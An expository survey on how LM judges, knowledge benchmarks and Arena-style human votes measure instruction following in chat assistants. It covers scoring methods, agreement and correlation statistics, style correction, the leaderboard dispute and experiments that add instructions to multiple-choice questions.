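# Limits of Language-Model Judges and Knowledge Benchmarks in Measuring Instruction Following by Conversational Assistants

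## What is measured, and how judges and knowledge tests measure it

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers turn one into a conversational assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, by training it further on dialogues and on people's preferences between answers, until it responds to a request instead of continuing it. They change their assistants often, and after each change they need to know whether the assistant still does what people ask and whether it is good to talk to.

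The direct way to measure how well an assistant follows instructions is to let people use it and ask them, which is slow and expensive. Developers have therefore relied on two cheaper methods. A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, often multiple-choice, and a model's score is the share it gets right. An LM judge is a second language model that developers prompt to grade or compare the assistant's answers. *HumanRankEval* (Gritta, Lampouras and Iacobacci, 2024) makes the standard criticism that both methods scale but struggle to assess conversational ability and adherence to instructions. Whether this criticism is fair depends on what goes into each score.

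Instruction following is how well an answer meets the requirements stated in the request, earlier turns, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). A constraint is a single requirement, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. Conversational quality is how well an assistant serves a person over an exchange, which includes whether its replies are relevant, clear, and suitable in tone, and whether it uses what the person said earlier.

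### One request and two answers

Suppose someone types: "In exactly three bullet points, without naming any drug, explain to a ten-year-old why antibiotics do not cure colds." One possible reply, the castle answer, goes like this:

- Imagine your body is a castle, and germs are trying to climb in!
- Some of those germs are bacteria. Antibiotics like penicillin knock holes in the bacteria's own walls, and the bacteria fall apart.
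- Colds come from viruses, which are much smaller and have no walls like that, so the medicine has nothing to smash.
- Luckily your castle has guards of its own, and in a week or so they will chase the cold away.

Another reply, the plain answer, is shorter:

- Viruses cause colds. A virus is a kind of germ.
- Antibiotics work by breaking parts of a different kind of germ, called bacteria.
- Viruses do not have those parts, so antibiotics cannot hurt them.

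The castle answer is the livelier piece of writing. It also has four bullets and names penicillin, so it breaks two constraints. The plain answer meets all of them and is a bit dull. (A pedant could object that "antibiotics" already names a drug, but the request itself uses the word, so the natural reading is that it rules out particular medicines.)

A knowledge test on the same subject might include the question "Why do antibiotics not cure a cold?" with four options: (A) cold viruses lack the structures that antibiotics attack; (B) colds end before the medicine reaches the nose; (C) antibiotics work only in adults; (D) cold bacteria resist most antibiotics. A model that could write either answer above knows enough to pick A. The question tests knowledge of the fact, so it does not measure the difference between the two answers.

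A short program could count the bullets and search the text for names on a list of drugs. It would fail the castle answer on both checks and pass the plain one, with very little computation and the same result every time. It would also pass a meaningless answer that had three bullets and named no drugs on the list.

An LM judge receives the request, one or both answers, and grading instructions. This is enough information to catch the fourth bullet and the penicillin, but the verdict may not reflect them. It may also depend on the grading instructions. Instructions to reward helpfulness and detail favour the castle answer, while instructions to check each requirement in turn favour the plain one.

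Only a reader can settle whether a ten-year-old would follow the point about "parts" and whether the limit is useful. A teacher with room for three bullets on a worksheet can use the limit, but a parent at bedtime may be delighted with the castle. The child may also ask why the doctor prescribed antibiotics last winter, and then the assistant's next reply, which a grade on a single answer doesn't cover, matters as much as its first.

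Among real models, too, a higher score on a knowledge test does not always come with a higher score for chat. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, scored several related models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, where the model GPT-4 grades chat answers out of ten. LLaMA-13B, a base model without dialogue training, got 47.0% on the exam and 2.61 for chat. Vicuna-7B, a smaller model that the team had fine-tuned on conversations, got 47.1% and 6.00. A version of Vicuna-7B fine-tuned on only about 3,000 selected conversations got 37.3% and 5.95.

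The chat grades there come from a judge, so the comparison assumes part of what is in dispute. Still, the direction of the result is hard to doubt. In the paper's example, both models correctly answer that Federal Reserve bond purchases increase the money supply. When asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA-13B repeats that answer three times in slightly longer versions.

### How a knowledge benchmark produces a score

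The best-known knowledge test is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, many of them from practice papers for professional and university exams. Random guessing gives 25%. In 2020, the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, and crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. The paper estimates that experts would score about 89.8%.

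The prompt opens with a line naming the subject, shows up to five solved examples, then gives the question with its four options and ends with "Answer:". The model then assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The scorer compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the model's choice, without the model writing anything. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.05, the other letters less, and "Because" 0.40, the scorer still records an A and marks it correct if A is the right option.

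A second procedure lets the model generate text and compares the output with the right letter, so an output of "Because" gets no credit. A third sums the log probabilities of all the tokens in each full option, including both the letter and the wording. The scorer can divide this sum, the option's log-likelihood, by the number of tokens so that length alone does not determine which option is chosen.

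The choice of scoring procedure can considerably affect a model's score. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares the three procedures on the same questions. LLaMA-65B scored 0.636 by letter probabilities, 0.637 by generated letter and 0.488 by full option. Falcon-40B scored lower than LLaMA-65B under the first two procedures but higher under the third, with 0.527. The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring procedure may not explain the whole gap. Developers also used their own prompts, and Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that non-standard prompting had made published MMLU figures hard to compare.

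The format demands little instruction following. A test in which the model generates a letter contains one constraint, "reply with a letter", and the versions scored by probability contain none.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public ranking of such models called the Open LLM Leaderboard. From 2023 on, it ranked over 11,000 models on MMLU and a few similar tests.

### How an LM judge produces a score

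To run a judge, a developer picks a set of requests, collects the assistant's answers, and puts each request and answer into a grading prompt. The judge model writes a verdict, usually with reasons, and a script extracts the grade. In pointwise judging, the model grades one answer on its own, for example out of ten. In pairwise judging, it compares two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either kind of prompt can include a reference answer that a person has written or approved, or a solution that the judge model has worked out beforehand.

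Zheng and colleagues point out drawbacks of each format. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (ten models make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950). Pointwise grades can miss small differences and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

MT-Bench is mainly used for pointwise grading. It has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, such as writing, maths and roleplay. GPT-4 grades the model's answer at each turn, and the score is the mean of the 160 grades. Some second turns test only instruction following. For example, one asks the model to rewrite its travel post from the first turn so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

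AlpacaEval is pairwise. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe a fixed set of 805 instructions, each answered by the model under test and by a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, returns a probability that the tested model's answer is the better one. The win rate is the average of these probabilities:

win rate(m, b) = 100 × mean over instructions x of f(z_m, z_b, x)

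Here z_m and z_b are the answers of the tested model m and the baseline b, and f is the judge's probability of preferring m's answer. Three instructions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 average to a win rate of 60%. A baseline compared with itself gets 50%.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the next benchmark, Arena-Hard. The researchers started with 200,000 prompts that people had typed into a public website, had GPT-4 Turbo score them on seven qualities, including specificity and complexity, and drew 500 from the high scorers. For each prompt, the judge writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It repeats the comparison with the order of the answers swapped, so each model receives 1,000 judgments.

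A win rate doesn't show which constraints an answer broke. If the castle answer beats the plain one with probability 0.7, only that number enters the average, with no separate record of the extra bullet or the penicillin.

### From single choices to a ranking

Those prompts came from the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. These human votes are the usual standard for evaluating automatic methods. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024.

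To turn votes into a ranking they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Every model m gets one number, ξ_m, and the formula ties the chance of a win to the difference between two such numbers:

P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_m − ξ_m′))

A computer then searches for the values of ξ that make the observed votes most probable. If there are only two models and one wins three votes in four, the fitted difference between them is ln 3, or about 1.10. Because the site deliberately shows close pairs more often, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote to correct for this. The original formula doesn't allow for ties, so Arena counts a tie as both a win and a loss and gives a decisive vote double weight, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025).

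Arena's published scores look like chess ratings because it rescales and shifts the ξ values onto a similar scale. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a model that wins three times in four is about 191 points ahead. Arena first used Elo, which updates ratings after each vote, so the result depends on the order of the votes. Chiang and colleagues switched to a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all the votes at once, because its scores are better for statistical estimation. Arena-Hard applies the same method to verdicts from an LM judge.

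The formula is simple because it relies on assumptions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identifies two of them. The first is that the comparisons are an unbiased sample. The second is that strength is transitive, so that if model A beats B and B beats C, A is stronger than C even if the two never meet. Because the formula gives each model only one number, it also can't show that an assistant follows formats faithfully but tells dull stories. Voters also choose their own criteria. Someone who enjoys the answer about the castle may vote for it without counting its bullets, so a ranking by human votes mixes instruction following with conversational quality, in proportions nobody has set.

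### Why the two methods spread, and what developers run now

The obvious reason to use language-model judges instead of human votes is that they cost less. Li and colleagues estimate that evaluating one model costs $20 on Arena-Hard and $10 on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval. Arena, which uses human votes, needs more than 10,000 prompts per model, and they list its cost only as "very high".

The time needed to collect human votes matters as much. In early 2024 Arena received one to two thousand votes a day and had about 8,000 per model on average, so a new model would have needed roughly four to eight days of the whole site's traffic to reach that average. Zheng and colleagues had to recruit 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes for checking their judge. A developer can run an automatic test on every experimental version of a model without recruiting anyone.

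Automatic evaluation is also partly repeatable. The questions and the grading prompt stay the same from month to month, but the judge model may change. Gritta and colleagues list frequent changes to proprietary judge models and withdrawn access among the drawbacks. Knowledge tests also still need people to write the questions. Li and colleagues report that GPQA, a set of 500 hard science questions, cost over $120,000 to produce.

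The benchmarks described so far are now mostly out of use. Hugging Face replaced the first Open LLM Leaderboard in June 2024. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the tests had become too easy and that some newer models showed signs of having been trained on the questions. The second version included MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and IFEval, a test of constraints that a program can check. This version lasted until March 2025, when burtenshaw declared the leaderboard "completed, retired, dead" in a post on Hugging Face.

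The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, is a good example of current practice. Version 5.0.1 of the company's index combines nine tests. It still includes knowledge questions, but in open-answer form. One set of 3,000 questions yields separate scores for accuracy and hallucination. In another set of 1,000, a language model checks whether the answer matches the reference, so knowledge tests and language-model judges have partly merged. Judges are also still used elsewhere, though less often as a single GPT-4 with a general prompt. For long office tasks, the company draws each verdict from a panel of three models by different developers, and part of the grading uses a checklist of yes-or-no items, which many papers call a rubric.

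Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from this index in version 4.0, VentureBeat reported. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) also removed IFBench, a rule-scored test of instruction following, saying that it no longer separated the strongest models. The company still runs IFBench and a multilingual descendant of MMLU separately, but none of the nine tests now behind the index's overall score is devoted to instruction following or conversation. Arena is still running, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites its leaderboard when comparing open and closed models.

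### Validity, reliability and the measures of agreement

A score is valid if it measures what it is said to measure, and reliable if it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. A judge that gives the castle answer nine out of ten on every run is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of instruction following, and more runs will not make it valid.

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, which is called meta-evaluation. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which the verdicts match. It is easy to misread because some verdicts match by chance. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 and human experts agreed in 66% of comparisons with ties included and 85% without them, but random verdicts would have agreed in 33% and 50%, respectively.

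Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement is p_o, and p_e is the agreement expected if each side assigned its verdicts at random while keeping its own overall rate of yes and no. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In a hypothetical example, a person and a judge each decide whether 100 answers to the antibiotics request avoid naming a drug. Each says yes 90 times. They agree on yes for 82 answers and on no for 2, so p_o is 0.84. Agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11. The judge caught only 2 of the 10 answers that the person marked as violations. If each had said yes half the time, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. Lopsided cases like the first are common in instruction following because a good assistant meets most constraints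 most of the time.

Agreement between whole rankings of models is usually measured by correlation. Pearson's correlation divides the covariance of two sets of scores by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the paired scores lie on a rising straight line. Dubois and colleagues use Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's computed on the ranks, because win rates and Arena ratings are not linearly related.

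Kendall's tau counts pairs. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if C of them stand in the same order in both rankings and D in the opposite order, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Four models make six pairs. If two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models, they agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

The two rank measures can give quite different values for the same data. For 20 leading models of spring 2024, Li and colleagues report that MT-Bench has a Spearman correlation with Arena of 0.90 and a tau of 0.64. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so, leaving ties aside, that tau means about 34 pairs are in the wrong order. All of these figures describe the ranking of models, not the grading of single answers. A judge can misgrade many answers and still rank 20 models well, provided its mistakes do not favour any one model, because such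 mistakes average out.

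## Comparisons of automatic rankings with people's votes

If an automatic test ranks assistants in the same order as their users do, a developer can mostly stop collecting users' votes. Several studies have checked whether language-model judges and knowledge benchmarks match people's rankings, and the early results were encouraging for both.

### The case for both methods

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and human labellers compare answers from six models to the MT-Bench questions. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with people in 85% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. Two people agreed with each other slightly less often, in 81% and 63% of comparisons. GPT-4 did about as well on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, matching the visitor's choice in 87% of cases without ties and 64% with them. The team also showed GPT-4's judgments to labellers who had chosen differently.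 These labellers found the judgments reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If each person independently sides with the majority nine times in ten, two people agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, while a judge that always gives the majority's verdict agrees with any one person 90% of the time. GPT-4's 85% agreement lies between these figures, which makes it a decent stand-in for a typical labeller.

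Scores on knowledge tests also agreed well with people's ratings. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, compared 160 academic benchmarks, including many MMLU subjects, with people's ratings of chat answers. They paid 2,104 annotators to compare each model's replies with those of GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single requests and 2,081 longer conversations. Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the ratings. One of the best predictors was a task that tests whether a model follows instructions that go against its usual tendencies. Safety ratings, however, tended to fall as benchmark scores rose, and ratings for help with language, such as making a sentence friendlier, had no clear relation to most benchmarks.

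However, the study compares only four models, the 7-, 13-, 34- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. Almost any two scores that improve with size will rank these models in the same order. Rankings of so few models can also match by chance. There are 24 ways to order four models, so two unrelated scores give the same order one time in 24. The study's 160 benchmarks and 55 human ratings form 8,800 pairs of scores, of which about 370 would match perfectly by chance if the scores were unrelated. Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's ratings from its benchmark scores, but they had to fit the formula on the other three models with about 150 predictors, and they warn against reading too much into the result.

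Gritta and colleagues compared benchmark scores with Arena ratings from November 2023 for fairly small, open models from several developers. The Pearson correlation with the ratings was 0.92 for MT-Bench, 0.85 for the knowledge-based Open LLM Leaderboard, and 0.96 for their own method, HumanRankEval. The leaderboard's exam-like questions therefore came fairly close to matching a judge that reads whole conversations. But the leaderboard made mistakes that matter to a developer. For example, it scored Zephyr-7B well above Vicuna-13B, which voters liked at least as much.

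The gap between the two methods looks wider in Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, who compared the scores of eight leading models. Unlike Arena-Hard, HELM, a suite from Stanford, and LiveBench, which updates its questions, score answers against known solutions. The Pearson correlations were:

| | Arena votes | Arena-Hard | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.81 | | |
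| HELM | 0.68 | 0.40 | |
| LiveBench | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

HELM and LiveBench rank the models almost identically, and Arena-Hard's ranking is closer to the one from people's votes than to either of theirs. This is a reason for a developer who wants a cheap substitute for votes to choose Arena-Hard's language-model judge. It doesn't show that the judge is better at recognising good answers, because the judge and the voters may share the same faults. Feuer and colleagues found in their own experiments that judges weigh style more heavily than factual accuracy, and they say that such correlations can't establish which kind of test to trust.

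### Comparisons from 2026

Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced nearly all of the models and most of the tests. Newer results are more mixed.

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) took 22 models that had both Arena ratings and answers to the 750 prompts in the second version of Arena-Hard. They used each model in turn as the baseline against which the judge, DeepSeek-V3, compared the others. On average, the judge's ranking had a Kendall's tau of only 0.48 with Arena's, which means the two rankings disagreed on the order of about 60 of the 231 pairs of models.

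The tau between the judge's ranking and the voters' was 0.58 with Qwen3 32B as the baseline, but only 0.32 with o3, the strongest model in the set. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts didn't help rank the others. But a poor choice of baseline explains only part of the mismatch. The baseline rankings matched the ranking the judge produced by comparing all the models with each other directly, with an average tau of 0.90, so the judge agreed with itself much more than with the voters.

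A study from October 2026 gives a better result for judges. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten AI agents each train the same base model into an assistant, then tested the ten assistants on 20 benchmarks and in blind votes. These are the Spearman correlations with the votes:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | chat, graded by a judge | 0.95 |
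| Arena-Hard | chat, graded by a judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA | hard science questions | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT | competition mathematics | −0.30 |

With ten models, a correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance, so the mathematics tests show no clear relation to people's votes. The assistant with the best AIME score came eighth in the votes. It was trained to reason at length, which helped with the mathematics but often led it to give people short or forced answers.

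Part of GPQA's correlation with people's votes may have little to do with knowledge, because in this study the test was also a crude test of following a format. It required a last line of the form "Answer: X". One assistant left that line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, and another left it out of 1,335 and scored 10.3%. Both were among the three assistants that voters liked least. A scorer that only compared the probabilities of the four letters would have missed these failures.

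Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the votes on its own assistant and three more days of training. In the second round of voting, eight of the ten assistants came closer to NVIDIA's own assistant, the reference in both rounds. Benchmark scores barely changed, and their changes had a correlation of −0.19 with the changes in votes, which with ten models is no evidence of any relation. This is a problem for developers, who usually want to know whether their latest change made an assistant better. Benchmark progress and votes had correlated at 0.73 across the ten assistants before the extra training, but that correlation did not help predict which of them people would like more after another round.

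### Why a high correlation can mislead

Most of these studies compare too few models to estimate a correlation precisely. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 for fifteen models when the true correlation is near zero, and cites advice to use at least ten. The usual approximation, 1/√(n − 1), gives 0.38 for eight models and 0.58 for four. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval around Feuer and colleagues' correlation of 0.81 runs from about 0.25 to 0.96, and the interval around their 0.40 from −0.42 to 0.86. The order of the figures in their table is plausible, but eight models are too few to establish it.

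Small samples can also make an ordinary result look impressive. *DR-Arena* (2026), an automatic test of assistants that research questions on the web, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with human votes. The comparison covers six models, and a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by one swap of adjacent models. The Pearson correlation for the same six models is 0.74.

A larger sample would not remove the effect of general ability. Developers who have more data, computing power and skill tend to produce models that are better at most things, so nearly all scores rise together. Suppose that a knowledge test correlates at 0.95 with general ability, that human votes correlate with it at 0.90, and that the two have nothing else in common. They will still correlate with each other at

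0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86

This nearly matches the figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard, and it would arise even if the test measured nothing about instruction following beyond what general ability implies. Such a correlation holds as long as developers train their models for chat in similar ways, but fails when the chat training changes and the models' knowledge doesn't. LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-7B, for example, had nearly equal exam scores but very different chat grades.

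The range of models matters as well. Suppose a metric equals true quality plus random noise, and write s_q for the standard deviation of quality among the models and s_e for that of the noise. The correlation between the metric and quality is then

r = s_q / √(s_q² + s_e²)

Let s_q be 1 across a wide field of models, from the feeble to the excellent. A correlation of 0.95 requires s_e² = 1/0.95² − 1 = 0.108. Now keep only models of similar strength, so that the spread of quality shrinks to a third while the noise stays the same:

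r = 0.333 / √(0.111 + 0.108) = 0.71

If the spread shrinks to a tenth of its original size, r falls to 0.29 because the differences the metric has to detect are smaller, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. Developers usually work in this narrow range, comparing this week's version with last week's or their best model with a rival's.

Real data show the same pattern. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices that had to estimate models' capability, found a benchmark whose raw accuracy correlated at only 0.21 with capability among models of similar ability. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time for closely matched models and nearly 100% of the time for the most unequal pairs. Feuer and colleagues' table covers only leading models, and this narrower range may also explain some of the difference between its lower figures for knowledge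 tests and Gritta and colleagues' 0.85.

Finally, a judge can rank models correctly while getting many individual verdicts wrong. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 60% of 500 prompts, and a judge gets 30% of its verdicts wrong at random. The judge should then favour A on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the prompts, which is enough to put A ahead about 96% of the time, even though about 150 verdicts are wrong. These errors may not matter for a leaderboard, but they will affect anyone who uses the verdicts to find out which instructions the assistant ignores or to pick answers for further training.

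### What votes reward

All of these comparisons treat human votes as the standard, so it matters what people vote for. In Huang and colleagues' study, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

Votes also depend on tone. Arena had a language model classify the tone of answers on its site and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. They lost narrowly even to very negative answers, probably because some visitors ask the assistant to insult them. On this evidence, the cheerful castle answer would have a good chance of beating the plain one, despite its extra bullet and its mention of penicillin.

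People and LM judges can favor different features of a response. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected votes on pairs of complete data analyses that users had requested for their own data, and gave 500 of the pairs to three LM judges. People chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did on average, and the longer report 11.3% more often. The judges more often chose analyses with more tool calls, and their explanations put more weight on validation and consistent numbers. A low correlation with votes could therefore mean that a judge responds to something voters overlook.

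Votes also record limited information. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes a button that lets Arena visitors vote "both are bad". When Huang and colleagues fitted their ratings with Arena's method, they counted that vote as half a win for each side, the same as a tie. If two assistants both ignore the limit of three bullets, their ratings aren't penalized for it.

### Correcting votes for style

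Arena's operators have tried to separate style from the rest. The method appears in Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They add terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ·z))

Here z describes how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, and γ contains the weight of each difference. The difference for each feature f is (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B), which measures the gap relative to the two answers' total. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The leaderboard estimates γ and the models' strengths, ξ, together from the votes, then ranks models by ξ alone, as if all answers had the same style.

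In 2024, the correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. Length had by far the largest weight in the correction. According to Huang and colleagues, the corrected ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025.

It is harder to tell whether the correction removes a bias or part of what makes an answer good. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out that their analysis is observational, and that a longer answer may be better because it contains more, such as the steps of an argument. In Huang and colleagues' second round of voting, for example, NVIDIA's assistant led the one trained by GPT-6 Astra by 1,134 points to 1,041. After the correction the two were nearly level, at 1,054 and 1,061. Yet when the researchers asked voters to judge more direct matches between the two, NVIDIA's assistant won 39 of 65 and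 lost 18.

Another assistant in that study went from a median of 61 tokens per answer to 508, and its corrected rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's to 35 below. The 61-token answers had probably left out things people wanted, since correcting for length should have removed most of the gain if the extra length did not make answers more useful. The weights also varied, with lists and bold text counting for more than length in the first round, and length counting most and bold text for nothing in the second. A corrected rating is useful for checking whether a model's lead depends on its formatting, but it does not measure substance.

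### The dispute over the leaderboard

Developers could also influence the rankings by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best one's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which examined data on 2 million Arena comparisons and 243 models, found that Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. The paper discloses that most of its authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena.

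Picking the highest score among several versions of a model inflates the result, even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score among 27 identical versions will be about 20 points too high on average. This advantage is small, equivalent to winning 53% of votes against an equally good model, but it can change the order of closely ranked models.

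The paper also found that access to data was very uneven. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The site had quietly retired 205 models, although its official list of retired models included only 47. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%.

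Arena published a reply that disputes much of this. It says that its rules on testing before release had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit private versions. It estimates that 50 such tests add about 11 points to a score after 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in. It also says that open models had received 40.9% of the data, not 8.8%. That disagreement is largely about definitions, since the published paper counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones, and the two together total 38.6%. Arena did promise to mark retired models clearly, and to label scores as provisional when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

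The reply is persuasive on the statistical point, because new votes gradually correct a score that was high by luck. They don't help when the versions really differ and the developer keeps the one that voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit of testing, since it helps developers find their best models. That is reasonable if voters favor responses for the right reasons, but when Arena controlled for style, sentiment and emojis in its own analysis of tone, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking.

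Arena is also right that the training experiment used Arena-Hard, which is scored by a language-model judge rather than human voters. This makes the result more worrying for anyone who relies on judges. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena, so training on Arena's data can raise a model's judge score and probably its standing with voters as well. The two rankings would then agree more closely, but neither would be a better guide to how the assistant handles other requests.

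A smaller problem affects comparisons between versions of the same model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that Arena's order of models is robust, but that the odds it implies between such versions are too close to even, by about 9% on a logarithmic scale. A new version that beats the old one 60% of the time would appear to win about 59% of the time. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, but it affects the comparison between new and old versions, which developers care about most.

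### How far people agree with each other

Even careful annotators often differ. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had six people compare the same 120 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. After leaving out one person who agreed less with the others, the researchers found moderate agreement among the remaining five, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47. This measure works much like kappa but allows for more than two annotators.

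Most of the disagreement was about whether there was a winner. In 63% of the cases where two annotators differed, one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68. Counting ties also lowered agreement between people in Zheng and colleagues' data, from 81% to 63%. A study that drops ties therefore drops many of the hard cases, which will make its judge look better.

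Disagreement among people also limits how well any judge can score. Casu and colleagues compared each annotator with the other four, using a version of kappa that gives half credit when one side declares a tie and the other doesn't. The annotators scored between 0.30 and 0.41, and the best of six LM judges scored 0.32. By this standard the judge was about as good as a person, although 0.32 on its own looks poor. For a question of taste, such as whether the castle is charming, it may be unreasonable to expect more agreement. The number of bullets is a matter of fact, so people who check it should agree almost every time, but they aren't asked to check it when they cast a single overall vote.

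## Experiments on knowledge questions

Models with higher knowledge scores often get more votes from people, but this correlation doesn't show what the scores leave out. A more direct test is to take questions that a model can answer and change something other than the knowledge they require, such as by adding an instruction, reordering the options or changing how a program reads the reply. If the score changes, the cause is something other than what the model knows.

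### Adding an instruction

Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (*KCIF*, 2024) sampled questions from five existing tests, including MMLU-Pro, and added instructions whose results a program can check. The 13 types of instruction include printing the text of the right option in capitals or backwards, adding one to the answer if it is a number, and sorting the wrong options. They tested 19 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and accepted only exact matches.

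The baseline task was to print the label of the right option. GPT-4o scored 0.81 on it and lost 36% of that score, on average, when the prompt contained an added instruction. Llama-3.1-405B scored 0.83 and lost 41%, and the weakest models lost about 90%. Scores fell by about 20% on average even when the models were only asked to print the text of the right option instead of its label. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B both scored 0.79 on the plain questions, but with added instructions Qwen2.5-32B lost 40% and Llama-3.1-70B lost just over half.

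The relative loss is the right figure to compare. If a model knows an answer with probability k and carries out the instruction with probability p, and the two are independent, it scores

k × p

so the relative loss is 1 − p, however much the model knows. For GPT-4o this puts p at 0.64.

To separate knowledge errors from instruction errors, the researchers listed in advance the wrong outputs that each would produce. For example, one question asked why antibiotics do not cure a cold, with an added instruction to print the answer in capitals. Writing "A" or the right option in ordinary letters counted as an instruction error, writing "COLDS END BEFORE THE MEDICINE REACHES THE NOSE" counted as a knowledge error, and writing that same wrong option in ordinary letters counted as both. These lists covered about 80% of the errors. The strongest models made fewer knowledge errors than the others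 but still made many instruction errors.

One group of instructions applies to the whole list of options and requires no knowledge, such as sorting the options and joining their last characters. GPT-4o managed this 63% of the time and Llama-3.1-405B 38%. A model can fail these tasks without ignoring the instruction, because it processes text as tokens rather than single letters, which makes reversing a phrase or picking out its last letter hard even when the request is clear. Instructions that don't apply to the question are better evidence of whether a model follows instructions. If the prompt says to write any numerical answer in words and the answer isn't a number, the model only has to answer as usual. The strongest models still lost 10–15% on instructions of this kind.

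Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, used a request that involves no spelling: choose an option that is wrong. They counted failures only on questions that the model gets right when asked normally:

failure rate = P(right option when told to choose a wrong one | right option when asked normally)

Without this condition, a model that doesn't know the answer would often pick a wrong option by accident and look obedient. These are the results for five sizes of Qwen3.5 on reading questions for middle-school pupils:

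| Parameters | Right when asked normally | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70% | 96% |
| 2 billion | 81% | 98% |
| 4 billion | 91% | 81% |
| 9 billion | 93% | 25% |
| 27 billion | 95% | 4% |

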